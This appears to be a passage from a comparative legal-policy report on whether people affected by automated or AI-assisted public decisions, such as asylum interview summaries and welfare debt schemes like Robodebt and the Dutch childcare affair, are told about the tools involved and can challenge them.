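Judge-made duties also develop slowly and unpredictably. Idaho's claimants waited about five years for a ruling on the formula behind their cuts, and the High Court confined *Eisai* to its facts within a year. An official who wants to comply cannot tell from such cases what to put in a letter. For a similar reason, the European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for a statutory right to an explanation. BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why an algorithm decided against them cannot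 challenge the decision even when it is wrong.

The statutes differ in which tools they cover, what the authority must tell people and whom they exclude. Only British law governs ACS itself, so comparing the regimes requires imagining an asylum authority in each place using the same kind of tool in the same way, with an official who sees the summary and makes the decision.

### Decisions by software alone

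The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a national law that has suitable safeguards. An organisation that takes such decisions must tell people so without being asked. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone who asks is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

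The word "solely" seems to exclude any decision that a person signs. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative assessment of a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked about her score, the agency outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only calculated a probability, while the lender took the decision. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried that nobody would otherwise owe the woman an explanation, because the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

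If Ruth Calder were claiming in an EU country, *SCHUFA* would help her most with her risk score. If officials nearly always refused people whose score passed the threshold, the score could count as the decision even though a person signed the letter. The ruling is harder to apply to a summary, which doesn't give the claimant a score that largely determines the outcome. A lawyer could still argue that an official who reads only the summary draws strongly on it, but would have to prove how the official had worked, and Canadian visa applicants have repeatedly failed to do that.

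In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) the Court set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, found her finances inadequate. What the firm later told her suggested that her credit was good. The Court held that the firm must explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had used to reach that result from her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Eisai wanted something close to this from NICE's model.

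The firm had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally refused access where disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court rejected this blanket exclusion. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A supplier therefore cannot defeat a request simply by calling its method confidential.

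Both rulings depend on Article 22, so neither would entitle an asylum seeker to be told about a summariser. The ordinary right of access in Article 15 has no such limit. It entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them, normally within a month of asking. If an interview summary is personal data, as the reasoning in *YS* suggests, the applicant can obtain its text, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. But they have to ask while the authority still has the summary, and the privacy notice they received when they applied may not prompt them to. It must state why the authority uses their data and who receives the data, but it need not mention that a language model will condense the interview.

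### Tools that assist, under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers tools that only assist. Its strictest duties concern *high-risk systems*, which include many of the tools authorities use to assess entitlement to essential benefits or to help examine asylum and visa applications. Under paragraph 11 of *Article 26*, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an authority whose high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people must inform them that they are subject to its use. Paragraph 11 does not require the authority to name the tool, say what it did in the case or provide its output.

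*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles people who have received a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies where the authority decided "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if an official signed the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU and national law may create exceptions. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the GDPR to limit its effect. It should add most where software only assists with a decision, since the GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover those cases. An explanation of a summariser's role would reveal that the official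 had a summary, but would not necessarily include its text.

### Is a summariser high-risk?

Article 6(3) exempts a tool in a high-risk category from these duties if it only performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment, or one of three other limited kinds of task, and does not profile people. The supplier decides whether its own product qualifies. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6*, the supplier must document that decision and register the system, and regulators can request the document. For asylum and migration tools, the registration goes into a section of the EU database that the public cannot see.

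The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, favour a narrow exemption. Under the draft, human involvement does not change what a system is for, so a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label just by requiring an official to review the output. To qualify for the exemption, a preparatory task must come before the assessment and have very little influence on it. A system that recommends an outcome or evaluates the case does not qualify. The Commission also treats tools that work together as a single system, so an agency that fed its interview summaries into software that proposed decisions could not claim the exemption for the summariser alone.

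But a tool like ACS appears to be exempt under the Commission's own examples. The exempt preparatory tasks listed in the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* include producing "neutral summaries for the file" without advising on next steps or suggesting outcomes. The system would lose the exemption if it added elements that were not in the applicant's statements, assessed credibility or linked the statements to the legal test.

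An EU asylum authority would probably rely on that example, and an applicant could dispute it on the word "neutral". The Commission also exempts software that files documents into fixed categories, but only if it omits nothing and does not rank the documents by importance. It sets a similar condition for software that extracts location data from a phone, which must not prefer one piece of information over another. A summariser leaves out most of the transcript and has to choose what matters. If making that choice would disqualify a filing tool from exemption, it is hard to see why it should be harmless in a summariser.

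The guidelines do not settle whether a tool whose summaries contain errors can keep the exemption. A summary that reports something the applicant never said has added an element to their statements. On one reading, though, the tool could keep the exemption even if its summaries failed specialists' checks as often as those of ACS have, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose and no supplier intends its summariser to invent facts. On another, a supplier who knows from testing that its tool regularly distorts what people said cannot describe the output as neutral. This seems the better reading, because the Commission wants to keep the exemption narrow.

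Ruth's risk score would be easier to classify. The AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services* includes systems that help determine whether claimants are entitled to a benefit. A score that predicts whether a person is honest would also be profiling, and profiling rules out the exemption.

### What the 2026 deferral changed

The duty to inform in Article 26(11) of the Act was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes benefits and asylum tools. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 26 is in Section 3.

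The new timetable does not change the Act's ninth chapter, which contains Article 86. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original start dates. On the article's wording, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. It would be difficult to use now, because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. An authority can argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. A claimant could answer that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and few claimants will want to pay for the litigation needed to settle the question.

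The deadline may be even later for older tools. For high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules start, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An asylum authority that introduced a summariser in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design could therefore argue that it owes applicants neither notice nor an explanation before that date.

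The EU justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. This is a fair reason to postpone the rules on accuracy, testing and certification, but a weaker one for postponing notice, which can be a sentence in a letter and needs no technical standard. The best defence of delaying notice is that an authority cannot tell people they are subject to a high-risk system until it knows which of its systems are high-risk, and the guidelines for deciding that were still a draft when the EU agreed the delay.

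### France and Canada

French law already requires notice even when software only assists an official. The 2016 law covers individual decisions that an authority takes "on the basis of" algorithmic processing, and official guidance says this includes processing that helps an official decide. The authority must put the notice in the decision itself, so the applicant learns of the tool only after the decision is made. Disclosure would be safer for a French asylum authority, though it might argue that its official decided on the basis of the transcript and not the summary.

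French authorities must then give details on request, such as the data processed and the operations performed, but these would not include the text of the summary. The applicant could request that text under the older French right of access to administrative documents. Authorities may refuse to release preparatory papers while they are still deciding, but they cannot refuse on that ground once they have decided.

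The strongest French sanction applies only to fully automated decisions. Since July 2020, such a decision has been void if it lacks the notice, but the sanction does not cover decisions in which an official had the last word. In 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if a protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works. The duty of notice gives way to certain interests, including national defence and public security. Parliament has also exempted the tools universities use to rank applicants on the national admissions platform. The Council accepted this in 2020, on condition that universities publish their criteria afterwards and say how far they used algorithms.

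Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal rule of the federal government, not an Act of Parliament. It binds the immigration department, among others, and covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". That wording is broad enough to include a summariser, although a department could object that condensing an interview does not assist anyone's judgment. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. For systems above the lowest level, they must tell people in plain language that an automated system will play a part in the decision.

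If the department then refuses a benefit or service, it must explain the system's role, the data and criteria used, and the system's output. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to giving an applicant the summary, though a department might describe the output instead of providing it. The directive is weak on enforcement because it gives applicants no right of their own to sue. A refused applicant would have to persuade a court that the department's failure to follow the directive made the decision unfair or unreasonable.

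The notice in Kémy Adé's refusal letter told her lawyer what to ask for, but it did not include the AI's text.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, which had banned most solely automated decisions with significant effects. The new rule generally permits them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. This general permission does not cover decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or religion.

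These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. If an official reads the interview transcript and decides the claim, the official is meaningfully involved, so the Home Office owes the applicant no notice of ACS under this Act. An official who just adopted the summary might not be meaningfully involved, but an applicant would have to know about the summary to argue this. Parliament has passed no general law on AI that would fill the gap. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group noted that the government had endorsed international principles on transparent and contestable AI in its guidance for departments but had not put them into domestic law.

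British applicants still have the right to a copy of their data, though since 2025 the law has expressly limited this to what a reasonable and proportionate search would find. The main obstacle is the immigration exemption in the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets the Home Office withhold personal data where disclosure would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. When the exemption was new, the department applied it to around 60% of immigration-related requests. Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, took the government to court, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the exemption lacked the safeguards the GDPR required. Ministers amended it, lost again in court in 2023 and amended it again in March 2024. The Home Office must now consider each request individually, weigh the risk to the applicant, record its reasons and usually tell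 the person that it has relied on the exemption.

The department would struggle to justify using the exemption to withhold an ACS summary, because an applicant who reads an account of their own interview learns nothing that would help them evade immigration control. It could more easily justify withholding notes about suspected fraud elsewhere in the file. The exemption does not remove the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but that right is of little use to a person who has not seen the data.

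From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act require federal agencies and larger businesses to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The rule covers decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, where a computer program uses personal information and either makes the decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. It can therefore include tools that leave the decision to an official. The policy must list the kinds of decision and the kinds of personal information involved. Whether summarising an interview is substantially and directly related to deciding an asylum claim is debatable. Even if it is, the applicant would find only a general statement about asylum decisions on a website, with nothing about their own case. To see the summary, they would have to make a separate request for their information.

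The table sets out how each regime would apply to an asylum authority that uses a tool like ACS.

| Regime | Trigger | Main exemption | Would the applicant be told unasked? | Would they see the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Notice: a decision by software alone. Access: any personal data | Restrictions in EU or national law | No | Probably, on request |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system that makes decisions or assists | Preparatory tasks | Not before December 2027, and never if the tool is exempt | No clear right |
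| France | A decision on the basis of algorithmic processing | Defence, public security and similar secrets | Probably, in the decision | Probably, on request after the decision |
| Canada | Technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement | No notice for the lowest-impact systems | Probably, before the decision | Perhaps, because the explanation of a refusal must cover the output |
| United Kingdom | Notice: no meaningful human involvement. Access: any personal data | Prejudice to immigration control | No | On request, unless the exemption applies |
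| Australia | A program that decides, or does something substantially and directly related | Intelligence agencies | No, only a general statement in a privacy policy | Not under this rule |

### Definitions that miss the tools in use

Critics of the statutory approach point out that an authority can often avoid a statute by adding a person to the decision. The British and GDPR notice rules stop applying once an official takes a real part in the decision, and asylum and benefit authorities nearly always have such an official. People are therefore least likely to receive notice when software shaped their case but did not decide it.

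Drafting can solve part of this, as the French, Canadian and AI Act definitions show. But officials use software for almost everything, and if a wide definition made them mention every program that helps, the same sentence would appear at the foot of every letter, where few people would read it. The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks is meant to avoid this, but it also exempts neutral interview summaries. It would be better to base the duty on what the tool produces. An authority would have to disclose any new text about a person's evidence, or any score about the person, together with the text or score itself, but it would not have to mention a search engine that finds the right page of guidance. None of the six regimes uses exactly this rule.

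### Exemptions that fall on migrants

The other serious objection is that migrants can lose out when a legislature makes exceptions. Britain has an exemption for immigration control. The EU keeps its register of asylum tools closed to the public, and the Commission's example of a harmless summariser comes from asylum interviews. Johari likewise sees the deferral as a postponement of safeguards that burdens people who have no vote with which to resist it.

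The deferral is weaker evidence of this than the rest, because it also covers tools that affect citizens who apply for jobs, borrow money or claim benefits. Johari also cites a provision that lets states drop the requirement that two people verify a result in asylum and border work, but that requirement applies to remote biometric identification, not summaries. The deferral may still hurt asylum seekers more than others, because neither Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights nor the new EU asylum procedure rules fill the gap it leaves for them.

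Governments reply that secrecy protects the system from abuse. Canada's immigration department withholds its risk keywords for this reason, and a person who knew which travel patterns raised a flag could plan around them. This supports exempting risk indicators and screening rules from disclosure, but it is almost no reason to withhold a summary of the applicant's own words. A well-drafted statute would treat the two separately.

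Supporters of legislation can add that a written exemption is at least visible, so opponents can challenge it. Open Rights Group and the3million forced the government to narrow the British exemption this way, but it took them nearly six years and two rounds of litigation. Legislation was supposed to remove roughly this kind of dependence on lawsuits.

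## The view that challenges by individuals are not enough

A law on notice can require an authority to disclose that it used software, but the person who receives the notice must still find the mistake, prove it and pursue an appeal, perhaps while ill or in debt. Critics argue that this moves the work of finding faults from the authority, which holds the data, to the people least able to do it. They want courts, auditors or ministers to stop an unlawful system as a whole, without waiting for each victim to win a case.

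The main evidence for this view is two welfare failures, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands. In both countries, authorities wrote to people to tell them they owed money, and those people had ways to object, but the practices continued for years.

### How Robodebt turned honest reports into debts

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The scheme averaged income figures from the tax office over a longer period and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department treated the person as possibly overpaid.

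Dan is an invented claimant, and the rules here are simplified. The benefit is $500 a fortnight. Dan can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar he earns above that. He is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. He then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in all.

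| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 ($26,000 ÷ 26) |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 ($500 minus half of $900) |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, pointed out in an article for Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people who work irregular hours, and for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. Whiteford had suspected the error in 2017 but found it hard to believe that the department was making it, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

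The department wrote to people like Dan about a difference between its income figures and the tax office's, and asked them to confirm or update their details. If Dan confirmed the correct figure of $26,000, the department could average it. To avoid the debt, he had to show when he had earned the money, which could mean finding payslips from a job he had left years before. In 2016, Parliament had removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts. If he sent too little information, the department decided he owed the money and could take it from later benefits, his tax refund or his bank account. A critic quoted in the Law Society Journal described this as shifting the onus of proof from the agency to the recipient.

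In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court approved compensation. According to the judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The judge also referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to the debts.

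### Why losing at the tribunal did not stop the scheme

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide the case afresh, and many who did so won. As the minister responsible, Shorten told Parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal had been questioning income averaging since 2016. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, made several rulings questioning it in 2017. But each ruling settled only the debt being challenged, so the department could cancel that debt and go on averaging everyone else's income.

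It could also keep the rulings from the public. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions of this kind, and they would have become public only if the department had appealed to the second tier, which it did not do. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". A person who received a Robodebt letter in 2018 therefore had no easy way to learn that others had already won on the same point.

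*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key 2017 ruling. She had not read the 2014 legal advice against averaging either. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a fair point, but the department only needed to notice that it kept losing for the same reason.

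### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays a benefit in advance to help working parents with childcare costs. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to choose which applications staff should check. The model learned from past cases and scored each application partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff who checked the high-scoring applications received no information about why the score was high. They could not have explained it to a parent who asked. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

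The model influenced whom officials checked, but a legal rule then caused most of the harm. The tax authority thought the law required it to reclaim a whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A missing receipt for a few hundred euros could leave a parent owing tens of thousands. Parents objected and appealed, but the Council of State, which ordered ministers in 2017 to open up the AERIUS nitrogen calculator, accepted this all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

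Parents could not get complete files either. In the cases of about 300 families who had used the same childminding agency, the authority did not give the courts all the relevant documents. When parents obtained their files in December 2019, officials had blacked out most of the text on many pages. An internal legal adviser had concluded in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated these families wrongly and should compensate them, but the memo became public only in 2020. A parliamentary inquiry that December criticised the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

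The affair is strong evidence that appeals can miss a systemic fault, because each judge saw a parent without the right receipts and a rule that the highest court had approved. It is weaker evidence for auditing algorithms than people often suggest. An auditor who examined only the risk model would have found that it used nationality, but would have missed the harshest part of the scheme, the all-or-nothing rule, which humans wrote and applied.

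### Taking a whole system to court

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system for finding people likely to commit benefit, tax or labour fraud. It combined data from several public bodies, and authorities tried it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The law did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them, so residents could hardly have appealed. Several civil-rights organisations sued the state over the legislation itself, and a trade union federation joined them.

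The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The District Court of The Hague did not order it to. But, as the Dutch contributors explain in Zußner's *Case 6* (2026), a comparative chapter on a biased fraud algorithm, the judges reasoned that without this information they could not check whether the state was describing its system accurately. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation did not strike the fair balance that the right to private life requires, and declared it invalid. The state did not appeal. The missing information counted against the state in this case, whereas in the Canadian visa cases it counted against the applicants.

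An organisation also has access to evidence that a single claimant lacks. The Dutch contributors, Verboeket and van den Brink, note that discrimination by such a system shows up mainly in the overall share of foreign nationals among the people it flags. A claimant cannot work out that share from their own letter. If the figures create a plausible suspicion of discrimination, Dutch law requires the authority to show that its system does not discriminate.

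This route is open only where the law lets organisations sue. The same chapter considers a Mr Capone, whom a fraud-detection algorithm has flagged and who cannot prove that he was unemployed while receiving benefits. The German contributors conclude that an association for unemployed people could not join his case. Even if the algorithm flagged foreigners more often, he would have to repay the money, because unlawful treatment of others does not entitle him to a benefit he cannot show he was due. The association could complain to the anti-discrimination office or the ministry. Dutch law allows group actions of this kind in the civil courts, but appeals against individual decisions go to the administrative courts.

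The SyRI ruling did not end the pooling of data to find suspects. The Dutch parliament has since passed a law that lets designated partnerships of public bodies, sometimes with private companies, analyse their data together. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, the law requires a person to check the results, requires the partnership to explain its patterns and indicators in a way the public can understand, and bans algorithms whose results cannot be traced.

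### What people do with the rights they have

Canada's immigration department has a triage system for visitor visas that is separate from Chinook. It sorts applications by complexity and can decide by itself that an applicant is eligible, though an officer must still check whether the person may be admitted. Only officers refuse applications, and they do not see the system's rules or its analysis. Das and colleagues compared the official account of this system, taken from the department's published impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, with applicants' experiences. They collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit, used software to group them by topic, and closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which contained roughly 160 posts, or about 5% of the total.

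In the official documents, the department rated the system's impact as moderate, at level two of four, and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The reviewers praised the decision-tree model for its transparency. But only nine of the 65 questions on risk asked for a long answer, and much of the supporting material, including the bias testing, was not public.

Applicants on Reddit tried to guess the criteria from one another's refusals. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for lack of money, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and asked, "Is this not enough?" Others compared bank balances, passports and waiting times. The researchers describe three inequalities: applicants cannot see the logic that officials can document, their risk of delay or scrutiny depends on where they come from, and the assessment leaves out the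 hardships of waiting, such as parents possibly missing the birth of a grandchild. They add that guesswork can lead applicants to tailor or misstate their circumstances, which gives officers more to check.

The study is small, and its sample is people confident enough to discuss their cases in online forums. It cannot show that the triage system caused any refusal or delay. Still, it shows that publishing an assessment may do little for the people it concerns. Even on a forum about Canadian immigration, people discussed how much money to show in a bank account and hardly mentioned the algorithm.

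Evidence from elsewhere suggests that many people do not pursue a remedy even when they know about it. Claimants have appealed fewer than one in ten initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment, the main British disability benefit, since it was introduced in 2013, although they have won most of the cases that reached a hearing. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the same success rate would not apply to everyone who did not. Robodebt is a simpler comparison, because the government had already admitted that the debts were unlawful. About 125,000 people registered for the 2026 settlement, according to SBS, which is fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 whom the scheme affected. Services Australia had sent notices to those eligible, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some of those who did not register had probably died, moved or decided that the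 payment was not worth the trouble.

### Public registers of algorithms

A public register might help by letting journalists, charities and researchers look for faults on everyone's behalf. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, covering 409 systems in 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses every entry. It counts features such as users, suppliers and data sources, then codes the descriptions for how they treat software, office procedures and staff judgement.

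Researchers who studied the entries in a government AI register found that 86% of the systems were for government employees, and that nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Entries typically listed faster work or smaller backlogs as expected benefits, and rarely explained how staff learned to use a tool or recognise its errors. One border agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to rank possible matches, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review them. The researchers conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied only the entries, so a tool with a poor description may still be well run.

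The register does not list Chinook under that name, possibly because the immigration department says Chinook contains no AI. The department's position also shows a weakness of any register that relies on departments to define what belongs in it. Canada's directive separately requires impact assessments, but the researchers cite a finding that only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a published one.

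Registers in Europe have similar gaps. The Dutch register was still voluntary in early 2026 and omitted many of the AI systems in use. The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but only as a policy, without a statute or a penalty. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. It has grown since, but still lacks the Home Office's two asylum tools. Even a complete entry would not tell applicants whether an official had used the tool on their own claim. It would be more useful to a lawyer or a charity looking for what several similar complaints had in common.

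### Testing, auditing and stopping a system

The simplest proposal is to test a system before using it on anyone. Officials could easily have caught the Robodebt error by taking a few hundred past claims with known payslips and comparing the true debts with the averaged ones. But their own lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, and the proposal that went to Cabinet left out both averaging and the legal risk. Testing therefore helps most when someone outside the department can see the results. In the Netherlands, the national audit office found that a majority of government AI systems had no impact assessment, including a third of those that departments rated high-risk. The Dutch Council of State has hinted that skipping one could count against an authority in court.

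*Independent audit* would have someone outside the department check its decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, unfairness and bias. It wanted departments to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and to explain on their websites how automation works. To address the unread tribunal rulings, it recommended that the tribunal publish significant first-tier decisions on social security and that departments bring them to the attention of senior officials. In March 2026, the federal MP Chaney was still calling for a legal framework for automated decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

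Auditors can fail too. Australia already had an ombudsman and an information commissioner when Robodebt began. A summary of the royal commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, records the royal commissioner's dismay that neither these bodies nor the tribunal had hindered the scheme. Among other things, she recommended that departments have a legal duty to assist the ombudsman's investigations, since an ombudsman who relies on a department's account can be misled about as easily as a claimant.

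*Group claims* spread the cost of a case and make a pattern visible. The Robodebt group claim began in November 2019 and settled in 2021 for about $112 million. The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to $475 million more in compensation. Missing documents can therefore hamper a group as badly as a single applicant, and this group needed a public inquiry to obtain them.

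*Suspension* stops further harm while someone investigates. Open Rights Group has asked the Home Office to suspend both of its asylum tools. Some tools are easier to suspend than others. Without ACS, officials would read the whole transcript, as they did before April 2026. Suspending software that calculates benefits could leave people without money, so a court or minister would have to arrange a substitute, as the judge in Idaho did by keeping care budgets at their earlier level.

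### What individual cases achieved

Defenders of individual rights reply that individuals exposed these failures. The 2016 and 2017 rulings against averaging came about because people had appealed. In 2019 two Australians challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. After the first woman sued, the department reduced her debt to nothing, which removed much of the point of her case. The second, Deanna Amato, continued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, days after announcing that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. In the Netherlands, a lawyer who represented families from the childminding agency spent years pressing for the missing documents.

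These cases also show the limits of the reply. The department could end a test case by cancelling a single debt, and Amato succeeded about four years after the scheme began. Individual challenges drew attention to the problem, but slowly, and they worked best when a legal charity or a determined lawyer took them up.

Stopping a system does not by itself return anyone's money. The SyRI ruling invalidated legislation but compensated nobody. Ending averaging in Australia did not repay the $751 million, and the government announced refunds only in May 2020, when the group claim was already under way. Even under the new settlement, payments depend on individual circumstances. Justice Beach approved a fixed payment of $1,750, without further evidence, for most people who had repaid unlawful debts. Those who had repaid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone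 who wants more must provide details and evidence of their losses, and Gordon Legal, the court-appointed law firm running the settlement, expects to start making those payments in mid-2028.

Ruth Calder would be in the same position if an auditor found that the tool that summarised her interview often misreported how far people could walk. Withdrawing the tool would not get her the extra payment. Someone would have to identify the claims in which officials had used the faulty summaries, write to the claimants and re-examine their evidence. Australia could refund debts in bulk because its records showed which ones came from averaging. An agency that had deleted its summaries, as Canada's immigration department deletes the working notes in Chinook, might know that its tool was unreliable but have no list of the people it had harmed.

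## Does an official's own reading of the evidence cure a faulty summary?

An agency that discovers its summariser has misreported interviews must decide which refusals to reopen. It can argue that it need not reopen any if its officials read every transcript in full. British ministers defend ACS on the same ground, and the barristers who advised Open Rights Group accepted that no issue would arise if officials properly considered the original material. The argument holds only if officials do read the transcripts, and if they can catch a summary's mistakes by reading the two together.

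### Briefings that left something out

Courts dealt with faulty summaries long before software began writing them. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, had found a rich uranium deposit on land in Australia's Northern Territory that Aboriginal groups were claiming. Its witness was vague about the location, so the commissioner hearing the claim underestimated how much the company stood to lose. The company then told the minister exactly where the deposit was. Two ministers later, the department gave the new minister, Clyde Holding, a summary of the outstanding claims that mentioned neither the deposit nor the company's letters, and he approved the land grant. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), Australia's High Court unanimously ruled against him.

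Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers cannot read everything and may use a summary. But if a minister "relies entirely" on a summary that omits a significant fact he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider that fact and his decision is unlawful. An asylum decision would surely be unlawful under this rule if the official had read only a summary that left out three weeks of detention and beatings.

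It can be very hard to establish whether an official read anything beyond the summary. In the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), an American father living in Australia had sent the minister letters from his family, prison records and a handwritten plea to keep his visa. These and other papers came to 213 pages. The department gave the minister a 13-page summary and a 15-page draft refusal, and he signed the refusal. The proof of his decision was a photograph of a ring binder, open at the signed page, on the lap of someone in a car. The refusal stated that he had considered the documents, but the courts found that he had read only the summary and the draft.

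He won anyway. The High Court held that a minister may read a summary "and nothing more", provided that it is accurate and fully covers the essential content. The lower courts had worried that the minister might have formed a different impression from the father's own handwriting and words. The High Court agreed that this was possible but did not consider it a legal error.

*McQueen* seems to favour governments, but it also strengthens the case for disclosure. If an official may lawfully read only the summary, the person's case depends on whether the summary is accurate, and they cannot show errors in it without seeing it. Joseph McQueen could examine his summary and did not identify anything false or missing. The department had also noted where each point appeared in his documents so that the minister could check, whereas the summaries in the ACS pilot had no source links. Losing a person's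 own words matters more in an asylum claim, where the official often has to decide whether to believe that person.

A 2019 Australian ruling also suggests that courts need not accept an assurance that someone read the evidence. The Australian lawyer Couper (2019) reports in the note *Judicial review* that the Federal Court found a minister had failed to consider material he had invited, because the evidence did not show that he had given it genuine consideration. Couper advises ministers to expect to give evidence themselves. In Canadian visa cases, by contrast, judges start by presuming that the officer considered everything.

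The main English case, *National Association of Health Stores and Another* (2005), concerned a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy. Sellers argued that the minister had not known about some of the research. The Court of Appeal dismissed the challenge. Lord Justice Sedley reasoned that a minister need not know everything relevant, but must know enough to avoid leaving out anything the law requires him to consider. Sedley also objected that the government had described the minister's briefing instead of producing it, because a court often reads a document differently from an honest witness. A court that took the same approach to ACS would want to see the summary itself rather than an official's statement that it was fair.

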